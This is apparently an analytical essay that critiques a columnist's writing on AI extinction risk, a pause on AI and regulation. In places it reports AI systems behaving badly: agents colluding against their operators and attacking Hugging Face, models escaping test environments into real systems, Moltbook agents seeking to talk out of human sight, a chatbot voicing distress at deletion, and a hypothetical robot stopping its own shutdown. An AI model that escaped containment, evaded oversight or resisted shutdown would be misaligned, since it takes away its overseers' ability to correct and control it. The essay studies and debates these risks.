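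Unlike the drone, these programs worked together against the wishes of the people who ran them, so the incident is Thomas's best evidence that a more powerful AI might do the same. But he does not say what the agents were trying to achieve, so readers cannot tell whether they were cheating at a task or had developed aims of their own. He reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, thinks this is more than halfway to a full takeover, but he does not explain what she was measuring. His description of an "army" that reads messages "like a will" adds drama but no information. *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) describes the argument over another dramatic retelling, which cast the agents as three successive "civilizations".

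### Rule without extinction

Thomas also imagined humanity surviving but losing control of its future. In *Will we worship the AI?*, written around the turn of 2024, he looked 15 or 20 years ahead and described three stages. First, AI does most tasks better and more cheaply than people, and jobs disappear. Then it succeeds by methods nobody expected, perhaps curing cancer or inventing terrible weapons. Finally, it does things that only another AI could understand, for reasons it could not explain to us. People would be "like dogs trying to understand economics", and they would treat AI as a god.

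Thomas jokes about this, imagining winter holidays for the birth of ChatGPT27, but the last stage contains a serious point that holds even if nobody worships the AI. If nobody can follow an AI's reasons, nobody can check its decisions, and a human who approves them is no longer in charge. People might lose control this way without a fight, because the machine's advice kept turning out well. Thomas's other pictures of machine rule are less helpful. He compares people to cattle, but farmers keep cattle for meat and milk, and he does not say what a machine would keep people for.

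Thomas returned to the subject of religion in January 2026, when Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched. He had installed his own agent, which he named Lola, and it read his emails and designed charts of his travel plans overnight without being asked. In *Has AI finally developed consciousness?* (2026), he reported that about 1.5 million agents had joined Moltbook within days. He wrote that they had founded religions, including "Crustafarianism", and debated whether their owners could fire them for refusing unethical requests. Some wanted to communicate where humans could not see, which reminded him of Skynet, the machine that turns on mankind in the *Terminator* films. He discussed Crustafarianism with the presenter Damian Thompson on The Spectator's *Moltbook* podcast.

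The posts are poor evidence of the agents' goals. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some humans appeared to be posing as AIs. Tech Brew (2026) noted that an unusual number of messages had identical wording, and that others looked like advertisements people had told their agents to post. It added that any imitation of a social network for robots would probably include a manifesto for destroying humanity, because such manifestos are common in science fiction. Thomas told his readers about the scams and the impostors, and admitted that no one knew the truth.

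Even so, he thought Moltbook "possibly" suggested consciousness. He argued that an ant is probably not conscious, but that it is harder to be sure about an ant colony, and that a crowd of agents may be similar. However, biologists call a colony a superorganism because its members divide up the work and act together, which does not show that the colony feels anything.

Whether an AI is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, hardly matters for human survival, because the danger depends on what the machine can do and what it is trying to do. A speaker on the podcast Clearer Thinking gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. If its owner reaches for the off switch, the robot will stop them, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. To do this, it needs only a goal and the ability to compare two outcomes, not a will to live or an inner life. A conscious machine might equally be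 harmless. Consciousness does matter a great deal for how people ought to treat AI. The practical danger on Moltbook, however, came from security holes, which could let strangers harm the agents' owners.

### The comparison with climate change

Thomas has twice ranked AI above climate change as a threat. Hinton did so before him, as Daniel reported in Fortune in May 2023 (*The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). Thomas does not deny that the climate is changing, and he spent part of July 2026 under a heat dome in France. But he complains that the press gives climate change far more space than AI.

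He supports this with a joking "unscientific count" of 156 articles on hosepipe bans in one weekend. Chatonsky (2026) makes the case more soberly in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* by comparing the institutions that deal with each risk. Climate change has the Paris Agreement, an intergovernmental scientific panel and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, and Australian law now requires listed companies to disclose their exposure to it. AI risk has nothing on that scale. Thomas suggests that climate change makes a better story, with sin, penance and small jobs for everyone, whereas the people warning about AI are the ones building it. That may explain why the public would neglect a real danger, but it is not evidence that AI is one.

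Thomas is right that human extinction would be worse than climate change. He accepts that climate change will cost trillions and displace whole populations, and he cites a World Health Organization estimate of a quarter of a million extra deaths a year.

Thomas is less careful with probability and timing. In The Spectator Australia, he points out that climatologists have never put the odds of human extinction by 2040 at 25 per cent. He is drawing a contrast with Dario Amodei's 25 per cent, but Thomas himself describes that figure as the chance that things go "really, really badly". He doesn't quote Amodei giving a date or saying that everyone would die. He also says that the AI experts' most optimistic figure is probably scarier than the climatologists' worst, although he had twice reported LeCun's estimate, which is far below one in twenty.

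Thomas tells his readers to do the maths but does little of it himself. A 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people means 400 million deaths on average. The World Health Organization's figure of a quarter of a million deaths a year means 25 million over a century. By this crude measure, AI is the greater threat if the chance of extinction this century is above about 0.3 per cent. The WHO counted only some causes of death, such as heat and malaria, but even if the true toll were ten times higher, the threshold would be only about 3 per cent. By this measure, AI is therefore still the greater threat if extinction is about as likely as the median researcher thought catastrophe was in 2023, but not if the chance is LeCun's 0.01 per cent.

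Some experts side with LeCun. In November 2025, Barry O'Sullivan, a professor of computer science at University College Cork, told the Irish Examiner that the AI threat was "overstated" (*Climate change a bigger threat to humanity than 'science fiction' predictions*). He thought it "foolhardy" to believe that AI was close to completing even mundane tasks successfully every time. But an unreliable system can still do damage, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to succeed every time.

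People also have fewer ways to act against superintelligence than against climate change. A worried person can insulate a loft or fly less, and governments know they have to cut emissions, but Thomas writes that "there is no 'bag for life' against superintelligence." Hinton said much the same in 2023: "It's not at all clear what you should do."

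## Whether he thinks AI can be stopped, and how his alarm has changed

In 2023, Thomas first considered whether companies and governments could hold back superintelligence, and he concluded that they would fail. He has since swung several times between delight and dread, usually with the latest news from the AI industry.

### The drug and its dealers

Near the end of *It's time to make friends with AI*, Thomas predicted that "these attempts to stifle AI will not work." He compared AI to a new drug that might cure every cancer and halt ageing while poisoning thousands. Taping up the dealer's front door would be useless, he wrote, because he would climb out of the window. Other dealers would appear, and rival companies and countries would make the drug themselves.

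He was complaining about the limits that companies put on their chatbots, such as ending conversations after a few minutes, and was not yet writing about a halt to research. He wanted fewer of them because he thought a chatbot with a personality could comfort lonely people. But if competition leads companies to drop small restrictions, it ought to lead them to reject a pause as well, since a pause would hurt them far more.

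In some ways, the comparison with drugs makes a pause look harder than it is. People can make many illegal drugs in a shed, whereas training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors could find. Rival AI companies also have a reason to agree to stop that rival drug dealers lack, since a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill its makers too.

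In another way, the comparison is too hopeful. A drug ban saves lives even if it only halves the supply, but if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI ban that stopped all but one builder might save nobody.

### Brexit, Dune and Sam Altman

In spring 2024, within weeks of setting out the experts' estimates of P(doom), Thomas attacked regulation. In *Is AI the biggest Brexit benefit?*, he praised Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had launched a month earlier. People could use it freely in Britain but not in the European Union. Anthropic had not said why, and Thomas blamed "meddlesome" European laws, including the new AI Act.

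The Act is a poor explanation, because Anthropic opened Claude to users in the EU in May, after the European Parliament had approved the Act that March but before it came into force in August. Older privacy laws, which Thomas also blamed, may have played a part. He did not ask whether any of these rules might reduce the danger he had just described.

He also described a conversation between Claude and Mikhail Samin, an AI expert in London. When Samin pretended that Anthropic was about to delete the model, Claude called the idea "profoundly distressing". Thomas sensibly pointed out that Claude was probably rehashing science fiction. But he told the story as one of Claude's attractions, even though a machine that resisted deletion would be dangerous whether or not it felt distress.

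His doubts returned in May, when he wrote in *AI is coming for artists* that he had always dismissed the "Butlerian Jihad" as fanciful but had "started to wonder". The phrase comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where it names a human uprising against thinking machines. Thomas was worried about work. A friend had got Claude to write a convincing imitation of the poet Philip Larkin, and a music program called Udio was producing songs that Thomas found lovely. He had also watched an AI-made music video that he thought would have cost half a million pounds to stage. The Art Directors Guild in Hollywood had reported that three in four of its members were unemployed.

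Thomas thought artists would be the first to rebel against AI, and saw an early sign in the anger at an Apple advertisement in which a machine crushed pianos, paintings and guitars. But he also gave a reason to expect a rebellion to fail. If Anthropic kept its next model from writing great novels, he argued, Google or OpenAI would let theirs do it for profit, and somebody in China was planning the same. He did not mention the Hollywood screenwriters, who had won limits on AI the year before by striking. Their success suggests that organised workers can restrict how an industry uses AI, although their contract does not slow the laboratories developing it.

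Later that month Thomas defended the head of OpenAI in *Sam Altman is not evil* (The Spectator Australia, 2024). Several senior people responsible for safety, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had just left the company. Thomas wrote that it was hard to distinguish real safety problems from "disgruntled employees" and differences of philosophy. He said he would rather AI research happened in Silicon Valley than in Suzhou or St Petersburg.

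Jan Leike, the head of alignment and one of the people who left, had made the distinction easier by saying publicly that safety had taken second place to new products. In preferring California, Thomas also assumes that somebody will build the technology and that the only choice is where. He wrote no column about human survival in 2025.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced on X that he was leaving the industry. His post had more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026). Thomas responded with *Can we just stop AI?*, in which he said Coxon had quit because the people building AI seriously believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, "and yet they still rush on".

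This is close to what Coxon wrote. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, quotes him as saying that these people "earnestly believe" it and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon also criticized how the companies behave. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though not fake. He said researchers see the hazards and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

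Thomas was struck that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. In a normal industry, Thomas wrote, the employer might have dismissed Coxon as a scaremonger. Thomas reports Hubinger's figure correctly. The writer and comedian Andrew Doyle gives the same figure and adds that Hubinger said there was not yet a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

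Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, like every P(doom). It also covers a longer period than Coxon's warning, which ran only to the end of the decade. But Hubinger knows the safety work first-hand, and his statement that nobody has a plan is more informative than his percentage. Other experts can check that statement by asking to see a plan.

Thomas had better reasons to take a resignation seriously in 2026 than in 2024. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had each admitted, in the summer of 2026, that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission (Fortune, 2026). Two current Anthropic employees, including Hubinger, had also confirmed parts of Coxon's account.

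That Saturday Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Bryant (2026) writes in *The Perfect Apocalypse* that Amodei warned that swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. In his column on the essay, Thomas reported that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within the hour, that Altman followed, and that by Sunday Amodei was on American television asking everyone to slow down.

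"None of it proves imminent superintelligence," Thomas wrote, though he heard in it "the sound of something ominous". He was right to concede this, because public agreement among three rivals shows only what they believe or what they want others to believe. Amodei's warning about the internet could also come true without superintelligence, since large numbers of agents might do great damage online even if each were less able than a good human hacker.

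Altman's support was also less of a change than it may appear, because he had already talked to reporters in Congress about pacing AI, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #179 Part 2*. Asked about deceleration, he said he "wouldn't use the word", but accepted "the need to pace it" as models became more capable. He was open to compulsory testing before release and thought independent federal audits made sense. A company could do all this and keep building towards superintelligence, so his position falls well short of the stop in Thomas's headline.

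### Could a pause work?

Thomas argued in 2023 that competitors would ignore any restraint, and Coxon's account of the laboratories supports this. Some people in the industry justify the race by saying they had better get there first because no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026), a belief every company can hold about itself.

Suppose two AI companies each think that racing has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that the chance stays the same if only one of them stops. A company that stops alone gives up its profits and still faces the same risk, so both continue. If both stopped and the risk fell to 1 per cent, both would be better off. Each therefore needs proof that the other has stopped, which a treaty with inspections might provide but a promise would not.

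Real races are harder to stop because they have more than two competitors, some of which answer to rival governments, and the competitors disagree about the odds of catastrophe. A company that puts those odds at LeCun's 0.01 per cent would have little reason to give up its profits, even if everyone else did.

Some people also argue that a pause would do harm even if it could be arranged. The most careful companies would probably obey it first, which would give the lead to the least careful. Chips would keep improving, so the first models after the pause might be much more powerful than the last ones before it, and engineers would have less chance to learn from small failures. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists similar reasons people give for not trying to slow AI down, including the idea that safety work is most effective just before the dangerous system arrives.

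These arguments have force while safety researchers are making good use of the models they have. They are weaker if Hubinger is right that nobody has a plan, because researchers would then need more time, or need to work faster, to have a method ready. People can also learn from failures only if they survive them.

Nate Soares calls for the strongest government action. He told The Spectator that states should be ready to use military force, as a last resort, to back the treaty he and Yudkowsky propose. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, published a week after Coxon resigned, Soares (2026) urges people to act immediately.

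Whether force is justified depends heavily on P(doom). An attack on another country's data centre could start a war, perhaps between nuclear powers. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone could accept that risk, but it is much harder to accept at the 5 per cent median that Thomas quotes. A 5 per cent chance is still ample reason to negotiate and to build a system of inspections. Thomas's evidence therefore supports trying for a pause more strongly than it supports enforcing one by war.

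Forlini complained that Coxon did not say what people were supposed to do, but Coxon had begun to answer by then. In a Fox News interview on 9 September, quoted by the Daily Wire, he said there was "no other choice but to cooperate internationally" because an arms race would be disastrous. He did not explain how to bring in a government that refuses.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Thomas raised this suspicion himself, calling the cynical explanation of the September statements "obvious" and mentioning that OpenAI had just shelved its plan to go public that year. A company that isn't preparing to sell shares presumably has less to lose by slowing down. Rules that slowed everyone could also protect the companies already ahead.

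Other writers go further. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself imposed the story of human extinction. Lennard (2026) objects in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026), the columnist Andrew Orlowski mocks the British prime minister for wanting to save the world from a killer AI that does not exist.

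Coxon's warnings are hard to dismiss as advertising. He told Axios in a *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and that he had nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He could still want fame or influence, but the company's share price no longer explains his behaviour. The charge fits Hubinger better because he still works there, but he is unlikely to attract customers by telling the public that his employer's product may kill them and that nobody knows how to prevent it.

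The warnings may even damage the companies. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) is sure that AI will not exterminate anyone but thinks the fear could strengthen the movement against big technology companies. Lennard's complaint can be fair even if the danger is real, because readers have limited attention. It applies less to Thomas than to the executives, because he began his September column on climate change with a weapon that had already killed three people.

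Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, disputes the idea that nobody can stop AI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he blames the "eccentric" way a small group of companies is pursuing AI rather than AI progress itself. If governments or investors fixed that, innovation could continue without the doom. This is a good answer to the comparison with a drug dealer who always climbs out of the window. A carmaker that thought its next model might kill everyone could not excuse itself by calling cars inevitable, and an AI company also chooses what it builds and sells.

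Newport is less convincing when he calls superintelligence a fairy tale. He wants to persuade the companies to behave like ordinary manufacturers, which would be more urgent if they could build superintelligence, because their eccentric ambitions would then make them dangerous. His remedy therefore fits Thomas's fears better than it fits his own scepticism.

These critics were arguing with the industry rather than with Thomas. *Counsel* did reply to him directly, but about lawyers. The Spectator has also published the opposite view from Toby Young, a Conservative peer. The New World's *AI isn’t a threat, says noted science expert Toby Young* mocks Young for reassuring readers about both AI and climate change, which Thomas takes seriously.

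### The age of centaurs

In the autumn Thomas turned to a gentler subject with *Welcome to the age of centaurs*. His friend "Liam", once a very strong chess player, believes that chess has a lesson for a world in turmoil, partly because of AI. He recalls that nobody thought it was cheating to play centaur chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team.

The centaur image is reassuring about work, at least for a while, though Thomas already expected the same partnership in writing to be temporary. The image also fits only when the human is in charge. In a talk quoted by onfocus (2025), the writer Cory Doctorow describes a "reverse centaur", a machine's head on a human body, in which the person serves the machine. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to test an argument is a centaur, but may become a reverse centaur if the job turns into signing 50 machine-written documents a day.

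The column does little to soften the warning about extinction, because a chess program cannot act outside the game, for example by locking its partner out of the room or copying itself to another computer. The agents that broke out of their test environments could act on other people's systems, and people worked with those agents too. Liam's experience shows that people can get used to relying on a stronger machine, but that is comforting only if they keep control of it.

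### Jokes and dread

Thomas often jokes instead of answering whether AI can be stopped. He ended his 2023 column by advising readers to greet AI "before it takes offence". In *AI is coming for artists* he asked whether people would sit back and let machines take all the good jobs, and said that if they did, they would at least have Udio's "catchy showtune version" of the revolt in *Dune*. The joke is funny because it concedes defeat, but it also lets him leave the subject without saying what rebels against AI should demand or whether he would join them.

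Thomas's humour brings the subject to people who would never read a paper on alignment, and it makes him sound less like a preacher. But it also lets readers who find the danger unbearable or implausible treat the whole column as a performance. In September 2026 he aimed more of his jokes at other targets, such as newspapers obsessed with hosepipe bans, and his account of Coxon's resignation begins with almost no jokes.

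He also likes to point out when his predictions come true. In a column about the French novel that September, he said "I told you so" after claiming he was not "cheap" or "mean-minded" enough to do so. Some of his pleasure in being right comes from the scorn he remembers from writers and technical readers. But being right about prose does not make him right about extinction, and people would have to decide how to respond to that forecast before they could know whether it was correct.

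In *Some of All Fears*, the podcaster Andrew Sharp (2026) calls anxiety about AI rational but considers the public conversation that September "absurd and irresponsible". The same distinction applies to Thomas, whose facts are often sounder than his imagery. For example, he borrows "something wicked this way comes" from the witches in *Macbeth*, which makes his description of London more menacing but doesn't explain the threat.

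His comparison with February 2020 is more useful. It shows how normal a city can feel when a few people have already seen the danger, and how little time a fast-growing problem leaves to prepare. But readers know what followed that February, which can make an AI disaster seem just as certain, even though most ordinary weeks are followed by more ordinary weeks. Doctors in February 2020 could also count the infections and watch them multiply. The nearest equivalent for AI is the pair of break-outs in the summer of 2026, which show that agents can escape their makers' restrictions but not how quickly that danger is growing.
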